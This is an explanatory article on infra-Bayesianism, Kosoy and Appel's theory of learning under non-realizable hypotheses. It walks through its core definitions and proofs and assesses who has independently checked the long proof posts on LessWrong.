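# Infra-Bayesianism's proof posts: what they prove and who has checked them

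## What infra-Bayesianism is and what counts as checking a proof

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and choose when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed it and have published it since August 2020, mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The main posts are long, and most of the proofs are in separate posts that are even longer. Forum posts aren't refereed, so anyone who wants to build on one of the theorems needs to know who besides Kosoy and Appel has checked its proof, and how closely. Answering that requires a rough idea of what the theorems are about and a way to tell a careful check from a quick read.

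### When the truth is missing from the list

A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each a probability distribution over what the agent might observe. It gives each hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. If one hypothesis is exactly right, which learning theorists call the realizable case, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions end up matching what happens. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry defines the opposite case as one where the true distribution need not be among the agent's hypotheses. Kosoy told Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP in March 2021 that most of these guarantees then disappear. Some survive if the world settles into a stationary pattern, which she considers far too strong an assumption.

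Non-realizability is also the norm. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, but the world contains the agent and possibly others just as complicated. Kosoy is interested in the problem because she wants formal guarantees about learning systems for AI alignment, but it also arises outside alignment.

The reply builds on an older idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes representing belief by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. In Kosoy's example, an agent considers an endless sequence of bits. It suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 and has no idea about the others. Its hypothesis is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, even a sequence no computer could generate. Averaging over the set would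 produce a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, which the agent was trying to avoid.

A set of distributions doesn't yield one expected payoff, so the agent judges a policy by the lowest expected payoff it gets under any distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, call the imaginary opponent who picks that distribution "Murphy". If the true environment is in the set, the policy's expected payoff is at least that lowest value. The agent holds many such sets at once and assumes the worst case only within each one, while giving the sets themselves ordinary weights that it updates on evidence.

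### A coin, two distributions and one update

A space with two points is enough to see the machinery. A coin lands heads or tails, and the agent holds two distributions, with the chance of heads at 0.30 or at 0.45. (Kosoy used the interval between these numbers in the interview.) A function f gives a payoff between 0 and 1 to each side of the coin. The expectation of f is the smaller of the two ordinary expectations:

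E(f) = min( 0.30·f(heads) + 0.70·f(tails), 0.45·f(heads) + 0.55·f(tails) )

A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.30, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.55. Holding both bets guarantees 1, so the pair is worth 1, although the separate values add up to only 0.85. With a single distribution they would add up to 1, but here the distribution that is worst for one bet is best for the other. Adding every distribution with a probability of heads between 0.30 and 0.45 changes none of these values, since a mixture of two expectations never falls below the lower one. The theory therefore takes its sets to be convex, meaning they contain all mixtures of their members.

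Now the coin shows heads. Suppose the agent would have received a payoff of 0.5 on tails. The usual Bayesian update deletes tails from each distribution and rescales what is left to 1. Both distributions then give heads probability 1, which loses the original probability of heads and the expected payoff from tails. The infra-Bayesian update keeps both. It leaves the probability mass on heads unchanged and records the expected payoff from tails as a separate number b. For the first distribution b is 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, and for the second it is 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275.

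Rescaling comes next and applies to the whole set. The worst case is 0.275 if heads pays 0 and 0.65 if heads pays 1. Subtracting 0.275 from each b and then dividing everything by the gap of 0.375 returns the worst cases to 0 and 1.

| Original chance of heads | Mass on heads and b, before rescaling | Mass on heads and b, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.35 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 and 0.275 | 1.2 and 0 |

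Each row is now an a-measure rather than a probability distribution. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a number of at least 0. A measure is like a probability distribution, except that its total can be any number from 0 up. The total of m represents how likely this branch was beforehand, and b represents the value already secured in cases now ruled out.

A game from Diffractor and Vanessa shows why b matters. The agent sees a fair coin and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says; on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has already settled on saying "tails" when the coin shows tails, and now it sees heads. If it ignores the tails branch, both answers have a worst case of 0, so it has no reason to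 prefer either. If it includes b, the tails branch's contribution to expected reward, which is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, then "heads" guarantees 0.25 and "tails" guarantees 0.5. It should therefore say "tails", which is also what it would have planned before the flip. The purpose of b is to secure this agreement between earlier plan and later choice, which is called dynamic consistency.

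### Infradistributions

The first technical post also allows pairs in which m has a negative part. An sa-measure is a pair (m, b) in which b is at least the absolute value of m's total negative mass. On the two-point space, a mass of 0.5 on heads and −0.2 on tails with b = 0.2 qualifies, because no payoff function between 0 and 1 can make the total negative. With b = 0.1 it fails, because a payoff of 1 on tails and 0 on heads gives a total of −0.1. The post compares these negative masses to negative probabilities in quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but not in the results.

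Two different sets of pairs can have the same worst case for every payoff function. To get one set for each pattern of worst cases, infra-Bayesianism enlarges a set to include every pair that does not lower the worst case for any payoff function. For a closed convex set, this means adding every sa-measure to every member.

An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets several conditions. The set must be non-empty, closed, convex, and enlarged in the way just described. Its minimal members, which determine the worst cases, must be a-measures. The expectation must be uniformly continuous in the payoff function, so that a small enough change in payoffs makes only a small change in value, with the same threshold for every payoff function. The constant payoffs 0 and 1 must have the values 0 and 1. In the simplest kind of infradistribution, every minimal member is an ordinary probability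 distribution with b = 0. The infra-Bayesian term for this kind is "crisp"; elsewhere it is called a credal set.

In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021), an outside reader's guide, adamShimi goes through these conditions for finite spaces, where a measure is a list of numbers and the functional analysis reduces to linear algebra. He motivates nearly all of them well, but asks the reader to accept the boundedness and continuity conditions as a mathematical simplification without much philosophical meaning. That is reasonable on a finite space, but the trouble came from continuity on infinite spaces.

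The definition of "infradistribution" changed in December 2020. Under the new definition, payoff functions could take any bounded values, and the sets contained only a-measures. A theorem about infradistributions from August 2020 may therefore not be about the same objects as one from the following winter.

### One object, two descriptions

Every infradistribution H gives a value to every payoff function f:

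h(f) = min { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }

Here m(f) is the integral of f against m, which for a probability distribution is the expected value. LF-duality (Legendre-Fenchel duality) is the theorem that this translation loses no information. The resulting h is concave (a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the mixture of their values), never falls when payoffs rise, is uniformly continuous, and sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Conversely, every h with those properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. One can therefore treat an infradistribution as a concave way of taking expectations, without referring to sets. Kosoy told Filan she finds this view more elegant.

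The updated coin is an example. Only heads remains, so a payoff function is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the two a-measures are the straight lines 0.8x + 0.2 and 1.2x. The function h is the lower of the two lines at each x. It rises steeply to 0.6 at x = 0.5, then more gently to 1. Collecting every straight line that stays on or above the graph of h for x between 0 and 1 recovers the set. adamShimi draws the same kind of picture and credits it to Appel. In larger spaces, the lines become planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

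Verifying that a construction yields an infradistribution can take pages using sets but only a couple of lines using functions, so the proofs constantly switch between the two. A gap in the duality theorem would therefore affect many other results. The version for non-compact spaces did have a gap, which Appel later repaired.

### Compact and Polish spaces

The August 2020 theory uses compact metric spaces, in which every sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point in the space. Examples include finite sets, the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, the surface of a sphere, and the set of all infinite bit strings. The last is the one that matters for an agent with an endless stream of observations. The natural numbers and the real line are not compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on has no subsequence that converges.

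Both of those are Polish, however, and the December 2020 post extends the theory to Polish spaces. A space is Polish if its notion of closeness can be defined by a distance that makes it complete (any sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space) and separable (some countable set of points has members arbitrarily close to every point). The rational numbers aren't Polish, since a sequence of fractions can approach the square root of 2, which isn't rational.

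Proofs often rely on compactness implicitly. Every continuous function on a compact space is bounded and uniformly continuous. On the real line, sin(x²) is bounded and continuous but not uniformly continuous. It oscillates faster and faster as x grows, so no single step size in x is small enough to keep the function's change small everywhere.

Closeness between functions is also harder to define on a non-compact space. For example, consider the function on the natural numbers that is 1 at n and 0 everywhere else. As n grows, the function eventually becomes 0 on any finite stretch of numbers and stays 0 there. But its largest value is always 1, so measured over the whole space it never gets closer to the zero function. On a compact space, being close on every compact part is the same as being close over the whole space. On a non-compact space the two can differ, so a proof that describes an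 expectation as "continuous" has to specify which kind of closeness it uses.

Any single probability distribution on the natural numbers has nearly all its mass on some finite stretch, but a set of distributions may have no finite stretch that works for all of them. If an agent that plans for the worst case admits every distribution on the natural numbers, then h(f) is the infimum of f, and changing f only beyond the first million numbers can drop h(f) from 1 to 0. The December 2020 definition excludes this by requiring that, for any tolerance, some compact part of the space account for all but that much of the expectation's behaviour.

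### The authors and the main posts

At the time of the interview, Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. She had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and about five on alignment. According to the introduction to the sequence, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel typed everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches. This left Appel responsible for most of the detailed argument. Alex Mennen commented on drafts, and two others helped a bit with editing.

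| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence | Motivation, Murphy, the role of b |
| August 2020 | Basic Inframeasure Theory | Infradistributions, LF-duality and updating on compact spaces |
| August 2020 | Belief Functions And Decision Theory | Hypotheses that assign a set of a-measures to each policy; environments that predict the agent |
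| December 2020 | Less Basic Inframeasure Theory (LBIT) | Polish spaces, the revised definition, distances between infradistributions |
| March 2021 | Inframeasures and Domain Theory | Links to domain theory, a branch of mathematics used to model computation |
| April 2021 | The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs | Several ways of writing down a decision problem, and translations between them |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Hypotheses about physics and computation together |

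The last of these applications is the most ambitious. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) drop the sharp line between agent and environment and use a construction called the bridge transform to work out which computations the physical world runs. They use only finite sets for simplicity, and they replace infradistributions with a mirror-image version suited to losses. They say this change is purely notational, and that Appel first wrote most of the proofs with infradistributions and then converted them.

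Newcomers can now start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 sequence that builds up from ordinary reinforcement learning. A notice on the original 2020 introduction recommends the sequence and warns that the older notation is obsolete, but it also says the old posts contain some results found nowhere else.

### Grades of checking

An independent check of a proof is one done by someone who did not write it. Such checks vary widely, so it helps to know who the checker was, how closely they were connected to the authors, and what they had to do to get through the proof.

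A co-author's reading is the weakest of these checks, but it has some value. Appel wrote out most of the proofs, so Kosoy can check them as a second reader. She can notice where an argument departs from her sketch or a statement is stronger than she meant. But a co-author is poorly placed to notice an assumption that both of them make without thinking. Choosing the wrong notion of closeness for functions is a plausible example.

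An author's student or mentee has to learn the material along the way, so they read more slowly, which helps them find gaps. But when they get stuck, they ask the author, whose explanation helps them understand without fixing the gap in the post. They also tend to blame their own ignorance when a step doesn't follow. Their reading is therefore decent evidence that the argument can be explained, but weaker evidence that the written proof is complete.

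When an outside reader shows why a line in a proof fails and the authors concede, that is strong evidence that someone understood that line. The pages on either side may still have had no readers, and a lack of error reports means little unless we know how many people were looking. Readers of the first technical post pointed out a misspelt "sa-measure" and an unclosed bracket. Someone could notice both without following any of the proofs, so these corrections show only that someone looked at the page.

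The same caution applies to good expositions. adamShimi worked through the early sequence with generous help from both authors and wrote one of the clearest guides to it. But he tells readers that he won't explain every proof, partly because he isn't sure he understands them all, so his guide shouldn't count as a verification of the proofs.

A full re-derivation is much more demanding. Someone writes out a complete proof from the definitions, so they have to supply every skipped step and tend to get stuck if one is missing. The result can still mislead, because the new proof may follow the old one's route and inherit a hidden assumption, or it may cover only a special case. Gelb (2025), in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability*, matches one of her corollaries to a proposition in an original proof section and expands the ideas in more detail. This supports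 the proposition in her setting of credal sets, but it is suggestive at best for general infradistributions, with their extra b terms and masses other than 1.

A journal or conference referee is someone the authors did not choose and who probably knows the related literature. Referees are good at spotting a known result under a new name, a claim that contradicts a standard theorem, or a definition that doesn't serve its purpose. They may well not read fifty pages of appendix line by line, especially under a conference deadline. Refereeing also covers only the submitted paper, not a forum post that the paper cites for a lemma.

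The strongest kind of check is a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language so that a program such as Lean can verify each inference. If a step depends on a hidden assumption about continuity, the program rejects it until someone supplies the assumption. But the program only verifies the theorem as someone typed it in, so a person still has to compare the formal definitions with the intended ones. That comparison would take some care for a theory whose central object has already been redefined once.

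## What the proof posts contain

At least 22 posts consist of proofs of infra-Bayesian results, and no single page lists them all. LessWrong's tag page for infra-Bayesianism lists the five from August 2020, the two for infra-Bayesian physicalism and four short ones that Gelb wrote in 2025. The contents page of the original sequence adds eight for LBIT and two for the post on domain theory. *Proofs Theorem 1*, which supports *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs*, is on neither page. The safest way to find a particular proof is to follow the links from the main post.

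The reading times below are LessWrong's estimates. A dash means that the tag page gives none.

| Date | Proof post | What it proves | Reading time | Main post it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Proofs Section 1.1 | First results, up to LF-duality | 26 min | Basic Inframeasure Theory |
| August 2020 | Proofs Section 1.2 | Mixtures, updates, pushforwards | 14 min | Basic Inframeasure Theory |
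| August 2020 | Proofs Section 2.1 | Theorem 1 and the lemmas for Section 2.2 | 36 min | Belief Functions And Decision Theory |
| August 2020 | Proofs Section 2.2 | The Isomorphism Theorem, through to results on expectations | 46 min | Belief Functions And Decision Theory |
| August 2020 | Proofs Section 2.3 | Updates and decision theory | 31 min | Belief Functions And Decision Theory |
| December 2020 | LBIT Proofs 1 to 8 | Propositions 1–9, 10–18, 19–22, 22–28, 29–38, 39–47, 48–52 and 53–58 | – | Less Basic Inframeasure Theory |
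| March 2021 | Infra-Domain Proofs 1 and 2 | Results linking infradistributions to domain theory | – | Inframeasures and Domain Theory |
| April 2021 | Proofs Theorem 1 | The infinite semidirect product | – | The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part I | First part of the proofs | 21 min | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
| November 2021 | Infra-Bayesian physicalism: proofs part II | Second part of the proofs | 25 min | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
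| May 2025 | Gelb's proof section on reinforcement learning | Background results | 9 min | An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism |
| August 2025 | Gelb's proof section on credal sets | Credal sets and learnability | 10 min | An Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability |
| September 2025 | Gelb's proof section on decision processes | Decision processes with credal sets | 3 min | Crisp Supra-Decision Processes |
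| December 2025 | Gelb's proof section on Newcombian problems | Problems in which the environment predicts the agent | 2 min | Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism |

(A mixture combines several infradistributions with weights. A pushforward carries an infradistribution from one space to another along a function.)

The reading times show the proportion of proof to main text, but they are a poor guide to how long a check would take, since a reader can spend an afternoon on one line of a proof. The August 2020 proofs take 153 minutes to read, and the two main posts they support take 68. For infra-Bayesian physicalism, the proofs take 46 minutes and the main text 42. For Gelb's posts, the proofs take 24 minutes and the main text 72. Her proofs are probably shorter partly because credal sets have no b terms to keep track of.

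Appel put all seven of the technical posts from August 2020 online within 13 minutes, starting with the proofs, so those proofs were public from the start. In 2022 Appel declared some later results, Propositions 41 to 50 of LBIT, obsolete because they were correct but concerned the wrong notion of distance between infradistributions. Their proofs are in LBIT Proofs 6 and 7, which the sequence still lists.

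### The Isomorphism Theorem

Section 2.2 is the longest of the posts with a listed reading time. Its first major result is the Isomorphism Theorem, which is about belief functions, the hypotheses that assign a set of a-measures to each policy. A policy is a complete plan that gives a response to every possible observation over an endless future. Since nobody can write out such a plan in full, a belief function also assigns sets to partial plans, including ones that stop after a finite number of steps.

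Most of this information is redundant. According to the theorem, the sets for the finite plans determine all the others, and so do the sets for the complete policies. One can specify a hypothesis with either group of sets and convert between the two without losing information. Diffractor and Vanessa describe this as specifying an entire belief function with only part of its data.

The set for a complete policy consists of all a-measures that, when cut off at every finite stage, fall in the set for the finite plan at that stage. The set for a partial plan consists of the a-measures of every complete policy that extends the plan, cut down to the part of the future the plan covers, together with all their mixtures and limits.

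The earlier bit-sequence example shows the idea without policies. The hypothesis was that every even-numbered bit is 0. Truncating it after n bits gives the set of all distributions over n-bit strings whose even-numbered bits are 0. A distribution over infinite sequences meets this restriction for every n exactly when it gives probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0, so the hypothesis can be recovered from its truncations.

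Not every set of distributions can be recovered from its truncations to the first n bits. Consider the hypothesis that a 1 appears somewhere in the sequence. Its truncation to the first n bits allows every distribution over those bits, because the 1 could come later. Rebuilding from these truncations therefore gives the set of all distributions, including the one that is certain to produce 0 forever, which the hypothesis excludes. This happens because the original set isn't closed. Sequences whose first 1 is at position 10, then 100, then 1,000 get closer and closer to the all-zero sequence, which is outside the set.

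The reconstruction works for a closed set. Suppose a distribution μ passes the test at every stage. Then for each n, the set contains a distribution that agrees with μ on the first n bits. These distributions converge to μ as n grows. A closed set contains the limits of its convergent sequences, so μ is in the set.

The full theorem is much harder to prove. Every sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings has a convergent subsequence, but a sequence of a-measures may not, because the mass of m and the number b can grow without limit. The proof therefore needs a further condition to keep the relevant a-measures bounded. The sets for different policies also have to be consistent with each other wherever the policies begin the same way.

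Diffractor and Vanessa represent environments that predict the agent by using an imaginary outcome called Nirvana, which the agent reaches whenever it acts differently from the prediction. In the version that covers the most decision problems, Nirvana has infinite reward. Murphy will then never choose an environment with a wrong prediction, so the agent can plan as if the prediction were always right. They admit that this introduces "some mathematical ugliness", and the proofs have to handle the infinite values carefully.

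A belief function has to meet nearly a dozen conditions. The proof must show both that the conversions undo each other and that the rebuilt belief function satisfies every condition. Section 2.2 verifies the conditions one at a time, using roughly twenty lemmas from Section 2.1, so a reader needs both posts open. Checking only the theorem still requires reading a large part of the 82 minutes of proof.

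### One step of a proof

*Proofs Theorem 1* is a good example of how the individual arguments go. The theorem concerns infrakernels, which take what has happened so far and return an infradistribution over what comes next. In ordinary probability theory, the probabilities of each bit given all the earlier bits determine a distribution over endless sequences. The theorem shows that an endless sequence of infrakernels similarly determines an infradistribution over endless sequences, called the infinite semidirect product.

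The post begins with a list of five conditions that each infrakernel must meet and a sketch of the proof in eight parts. Much of the proof is an induction, which assumes that chaining the first n infrakernels gives a result with the required properties and shows that adding one more preserves them. The post does this for six properties in turn, usually by starting from the desired inequality and reducing it to simpler ones.

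One of these properties is compact almost-support, the condition on compact parts of the space from the December 2020 definition. A compact set C is an ε-almost-support for h if any two payoff functions that agree on C have expectations that differ by at most ε times their largest gap anywhere. The main tool is Lemma 2 from LBIT. When h never changes by more than the payoff function does, the lemma gives

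|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ (largest gap between f and g on C) + ε × (largest gap between f and g anywhere)

In a numerical example of the induction step, we want a 0.1-almost-support for the first n observations together with the next one. We choose a compact set C₁ that is a 0.05-almost-support for the first n, then a compact set C₂ that is a 0.05-almost-support for the next observation, whichever history in C₁ came before it. The claim is that the pairs with a history in C₁ and a next observation in C₂ form this 0.1-almost-support.

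Let f and g agree on all those pairs and differ by at most 1 elsewhere. After a history in C₁, f and g agree whenever the next observation is in C₂, so their expectations over that observation differ by at most 0.05. After any other history, the expectations differ by at most 1. These expectations are functions of the history, so Lemma 2 bounds the overall difference by 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.1.

The step requires a single C₂ that works for every history in C₁. If each history needed its own compact set, the union of infinitely many of them might not be compact. One of the five conditions at the start of the post rules this out. In these proofs, a condition that looks arbitrary in a definition is typically needed for one line of an induction. In 2022 Appel changed the definition to let the compact set also depend on a bound on the payoff functions, so anyone who reuses the step must now keep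 track of that bound.

*Proofs Theorem 1* cites Lemma 2 by name five times without proving it. It refers to a word-for-word identical proof in LBIT for one construction, and notes that the exact LBIT proof works for several properties of the infinite product. This is a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but a reader checking the post also has to check a fair amount of LBIT, finding each of those proofs and confirming that it still applies to the new objects.

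The main new argument shows that the infinite product, which is defined as a limit, exists. At stage n, only the first n observations come from the infrakernels, and the rest take their worst values within compact sets chosen in advance. The proof must rule out that the values oscillate forever or that their limit depends on the choice of compact sets. It first shows that any two choices eventually give values arbitrarily close together. It then uses the Almost-Monotone Lemma, which says that for any tolerance, there is a choice of compact sets for which the values, once they have reached some level, never again fall below it by more than that tolerance. A sequence that kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 would break this rule for a tolerance of 0.1. The values must therefore converge or grow without limit, and the definition makes sense in both cases.

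### The authors' warnings

Appel opens Section 2.1 by warning that the proofs have dense notation, logical leaps and a lack of editing, and offers to guide readers through them on Discord. In the introduction, Diffractor and Vanessa also warn that the sequence stacks new concepts on top of one another and is too much to read in one sitting. They planned a group readthrough on the same Discord server.

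An explanation on Discord leaves the post unchanged, and even faults that Appel has acknowledged can stay in the text. A reader of the first technical post was confused because it writes a signed measure as a positive part plus a negative part, where mathematicians usually subtract one positive measure from another. Appel agreed that the usual convention would be better, but said that fixing it might be painful because the proof pages were extremely laggy to edit. This fault is harmless once you know about it, but a reader who is stuck on a proof should check the comments under the main post, where Appel may already have acknowledged the problem.

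### Results without a posted proof

Some results have no public proof to check, though a few of them are easier to verify than that suggests.

Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem in the comments on the introduction, when a reader asked why the agent should plan for the worst case. The theorem says that nearly any performance guarantee one might want can take infra-Bayesian form. Suppose we have a series of increasingly strict demands, each setting a minimum expected payoff for every environment, and we want a policy that meets the strictest demand possible. Under mild assumptions, there is a single infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which that policy is the best one.

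For example, suppose there are two environments, A and B, and the demand at level t is a payoff of at least t in A and at least 2t − 1 in B. A cautious policy has an expected payoff of 0.7 in both environments, and a bolder one has 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B. The cautious policy meets every demand up to t = 0.7, above which it falls short in A. The bolder policy meets every demand up to t = 0.8, above which it falls short in B, so it should be preferred. But an agent that compared worst cases over A and B would choose the cautious policy.

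The b term fixes this. Leave A alone, but give B half its usual mass and b = 0.5:

| Policy | Value in A | Value in B: half the payoff plus 0.5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Bolder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The worst cases are now exactly the levels that the two policies reach.

The theorem, or something very close to it, has since appeared in *Infra-Miscellanea*, an April 2022 post by Appel that the sequence's contents page also lists. The post credits the idea to Kosoy. The theorem starts from a function that gives the value of every expected payoff in each environment. In the example, that function is a straight line for both environments. If it is concave instead, one can replace it with its tangent lines, each of which supplies a mass and a b. If it isn't concave, Appel first applies an increasing rescaling to the values that makes it concave in every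 environment at once. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Appel says almost all the difficulty is in finding such a rescaling.

Under the theorem's assumptions, though, a standard transformation seems to work. The assumptions require the function's slope to stay above some positive number s and its second derivative below some number M. Replacing each value v by 1 − e^(−kv) then makes the function concave if k is at least M/s². This makes the central claim easy to believe, but a full proof must also show that the resulting set qualifies as a hypothesis.

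In the same discussion, Kosoy said that one can reduce another well-known rule, minimax regret, to worst-case planning if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. Regret is the gap between the best payoff available in an environment and the payoff the policy gets there, and the rule is to make the largest such gap as small as possible. For payoffs between 0 and 1, this is the same as maximising the lowest value of

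payoff + (1 − best available payoff)

The term in brackets is never negative and doesn't depend on the policy, so it can serve as b. It does depend on the utility function, which explains Kosoy's condition. The proof missing here is only a couple of lines long.

The rest of *Infra-Miscellanea* is harder to check, because neither the tag page nor the contents page lists a proof post for its eight theorems. Appel evidently worked the proofs out in some detail, since one direction of the first theorem took seven lemmas.

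The largest gap in the public record is *Infra-Topology*, which Appel split off from *Infra-Miscellanea*, which had grown too long. *Infra-Topology* is 15 pages long, and Appel offered another 115 pages of proofs on request. It states seven theorems and nine propositions, including the repaired version of LF-duality for Polish spaces. Another theorem is that the infradistributions over a Polish space, when payoffs can be any bounded real numbers, themselves form a Polish space. The numbering skips from Theorem 6 to Theorem 8, which may be a slip but is worth asking about if you request the proofs.

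Appel identifies some of the questions that remain open. Appel is more than 95 percent sure that the right notion of closeness between infradistributions comes from combining two one-sided notions, one that approaches from below and one from above, but didn't write a proof. Appel is unsure whether the infradistributions still form a Polish space when payoffs must lie between 0 and 1, because part of the argument about limits doesn't carry over.

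The 115 pages do not appear to have been published since. Neither the contents page nor the tag page, which includes posts up to December 2025, has a proof post for *Infra-Topology*. This isn't conclusive, since the tag page also omits the LBIT proofs. The public proofs of Propositions 41 to 50 use a distance that Appel has abandoned. Anyone who relies on the theory for Polish spaces and wants to check the results that replaced them apparently still has to ask Appel for the proofs.

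## How many people have worked through the proofs

Nobody has counted the readers of the infra-Bayesian proofs. The closest thing to a count comes from David Matolcsi, who studied the theory under Kosoy and published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023. He reports Kosoy's view that only three people fully understand the sequence. Two of them are presumably Kosoy and Appel. A commenter suggested that Matolcsi was the third, but he had just written that he wasn't even close to fully understanding it.

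This figure is second-hand, and Kosoy could only count people she knew about. It also counts people who understand the theory, and someone can understand it well without having checked the twenty or so lemmas behind the Isomorphism Theorem. To be more precise, we have to look at what readers have written publicly and work out how much of the proofs each of them must have read.

### The authors as each other's readers

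Appel started out as a reader of Kosoy's scattered posts on incomplete models and found them interesting, as the two recall at the start of their introduction. They had been working on the project for five months when they published the introduction.

In April 2022, on episode 14 of AXRP, Filan asked Kosoy how she does research. She described a loop in which she turns an informal problem into mathematics, using the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make it trivial, and tries to prove something that takes real work. If she succeeds, she removes the assumptions one at a time. If the mathematics leads to conclusions that make no sense for the original problem, she revises the model.

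Her answer covered only her own method. She didn't say how she and Appel divide up conjectures and proofs, or whether they review each other's arguments. According to the introduction, which is still the best account of how they divided the work, Kosoy supplied nearly all the ideas and theorems and Appel turned her sketches into full proofs.

Kosoy's loop provides some check, mainly on definitions and the statements of theorems. If a false theorem implied that an agent should act absurdly in a familiar decision problem, she would probably notice when she applied it. She would be much less likely to notice a gap in the proof of a true theorem, or a theorem that fails only on some strange non-compact space.

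She does distinguish clearly between what she has proved and what she expects to prove. In the same interview she told Filan that infra-Bayesian physicalism could probably reproduce the usual predictions of quantum mechanics. But she had only sketched the argument, and except in some simple cases she hadn't written out enough detail to be completely confident. When he asked what bounds on an agent's losses the theory gives, she said that the article on physicalism doesn't prove any. Her answers also suggest that turning one of her sketches into a finished proof can take a lot of work, and Appel did most of that work for the 2020 posts.

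The update rule has support that doesn't depend on anyone having read the posts. Kosoy told Filan that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent rule, which they described in terms of partial orders over policies, without a-measures or concave functionals. Two groups reaching the same rule in different ways is decent evidence that the rule is sensible, but it does little to confirm the proofs in Section 1.2, which concern how the update behaves in the infra-Bayesian formalism.

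### Votes and comments

The eleven proof posts on LessWrong's tag page have no comments at all. Here they are beside the main posts they support:

| Main post | Points | Comments | Points for each proof post | Comments on proof posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Inframeasure Theory | 41 | 20 | 8, 8 | 0 |
| Belief Functions And Decision Theory | 22 | 7 | 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | 115 | 24 | 9, 9 | 0 |
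| Gelb on reinforcement learning | 29 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Gelb on credal sets | 41 | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Gelb on decision processes | 41 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gelb on Newcombian problems | 16 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The five proof posts from August 2020 all have 8 points, although Section 1.2 takes 14 minutes to read and Section 2.2 takes 46. This suggests that the same few people upvoted all five, since the scores would probably vary if different people had worked through different posts. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from established users, so 8 points may represent only three or four voters, who could have upvoted a post without reading all of its proofs.

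More approachable posts tend to have more points. In February 2023, Matolcsi published his review and a technical companion on performance guarantees in the same minute. Each takes about half an hour to read, but the review has 109 points and the companion has 9. Gelb's opening post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, has 57 points, more than any of her technical posts.

Readers tend to raise problems with a proof under the main post, so the lack of comments under the proof posts is less worrying than it looks. The complaint about the notation for signed measures, for example, is under *Basic Inframeasure Theory*. But LBIT has little discussion under its main post either. That post has a single comment, although it takes an hour to read, has eight proof posts behind it and changes the definition of an infradistribution.

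### Readers outside the project

Daniel Filan left the best evidence of close reading by someone with no stake in the theory. He posted line-by-line corrections in February 2021. In their interview the following month, he asked Kosoy how the minimal elements in the sets of sa-measures relate to ordinary sets of probability distributions, a question few people could have asked after reading only the introduction.

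He also pressed her on transparent Newcomb, a decision problem with two see-through boxes. Box A always holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if a predictor expects the agent to take only box B on seeing it full. Otherwise it is empty. The theory has trouble with this problem because a predictor that expects the agent to take both boxes leaves box B empty, so the agent never faces a full box and nothing tests the prediction.

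Kosoy suggested that the agent could add random noise to its actions. Filan didn't see how that would help, since the predictor could still leave box B empty and never be proved wrong. Kosoy explained that in the agent's model, the predictor forecasts the intended action, a biased coin then determines whether the agent does the opposite, and the contents of box B depend on the action the agent actually takes. Box B is therefore sometimes full even when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes, so the forecast can be tested.

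Filan accepted this. He had found a missing step in the explanation, and the author had supplied it in conversation. This was a useful check of an argument about a decision problem, but he could have done it without reading any of the proof posts.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, asked questions about Proposition 1, so he had read the mathematics at least that far. In March 2023 he offered a $500 bounty for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory, and he announced the result in May. He probably was not satisfied with the existing posts, since he was willing to pay for another explanation.

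Rohin Shah's experience is probably more typical. He summarised research for the *Alignment Newsletter*, so reading difficult posts was part of his job. About seven months after the sequence came out, he wrote that he had finally understood it well enough to summarise it, and he credited Filan's podcast. But he added that he didn't understand it very well yet.

His summary is good evidence of how much a reader can understand without the proofs. He correctly explains, with his own example, why an update has to keep track of b, without using LF-duality or the Isomorphism Theorem.

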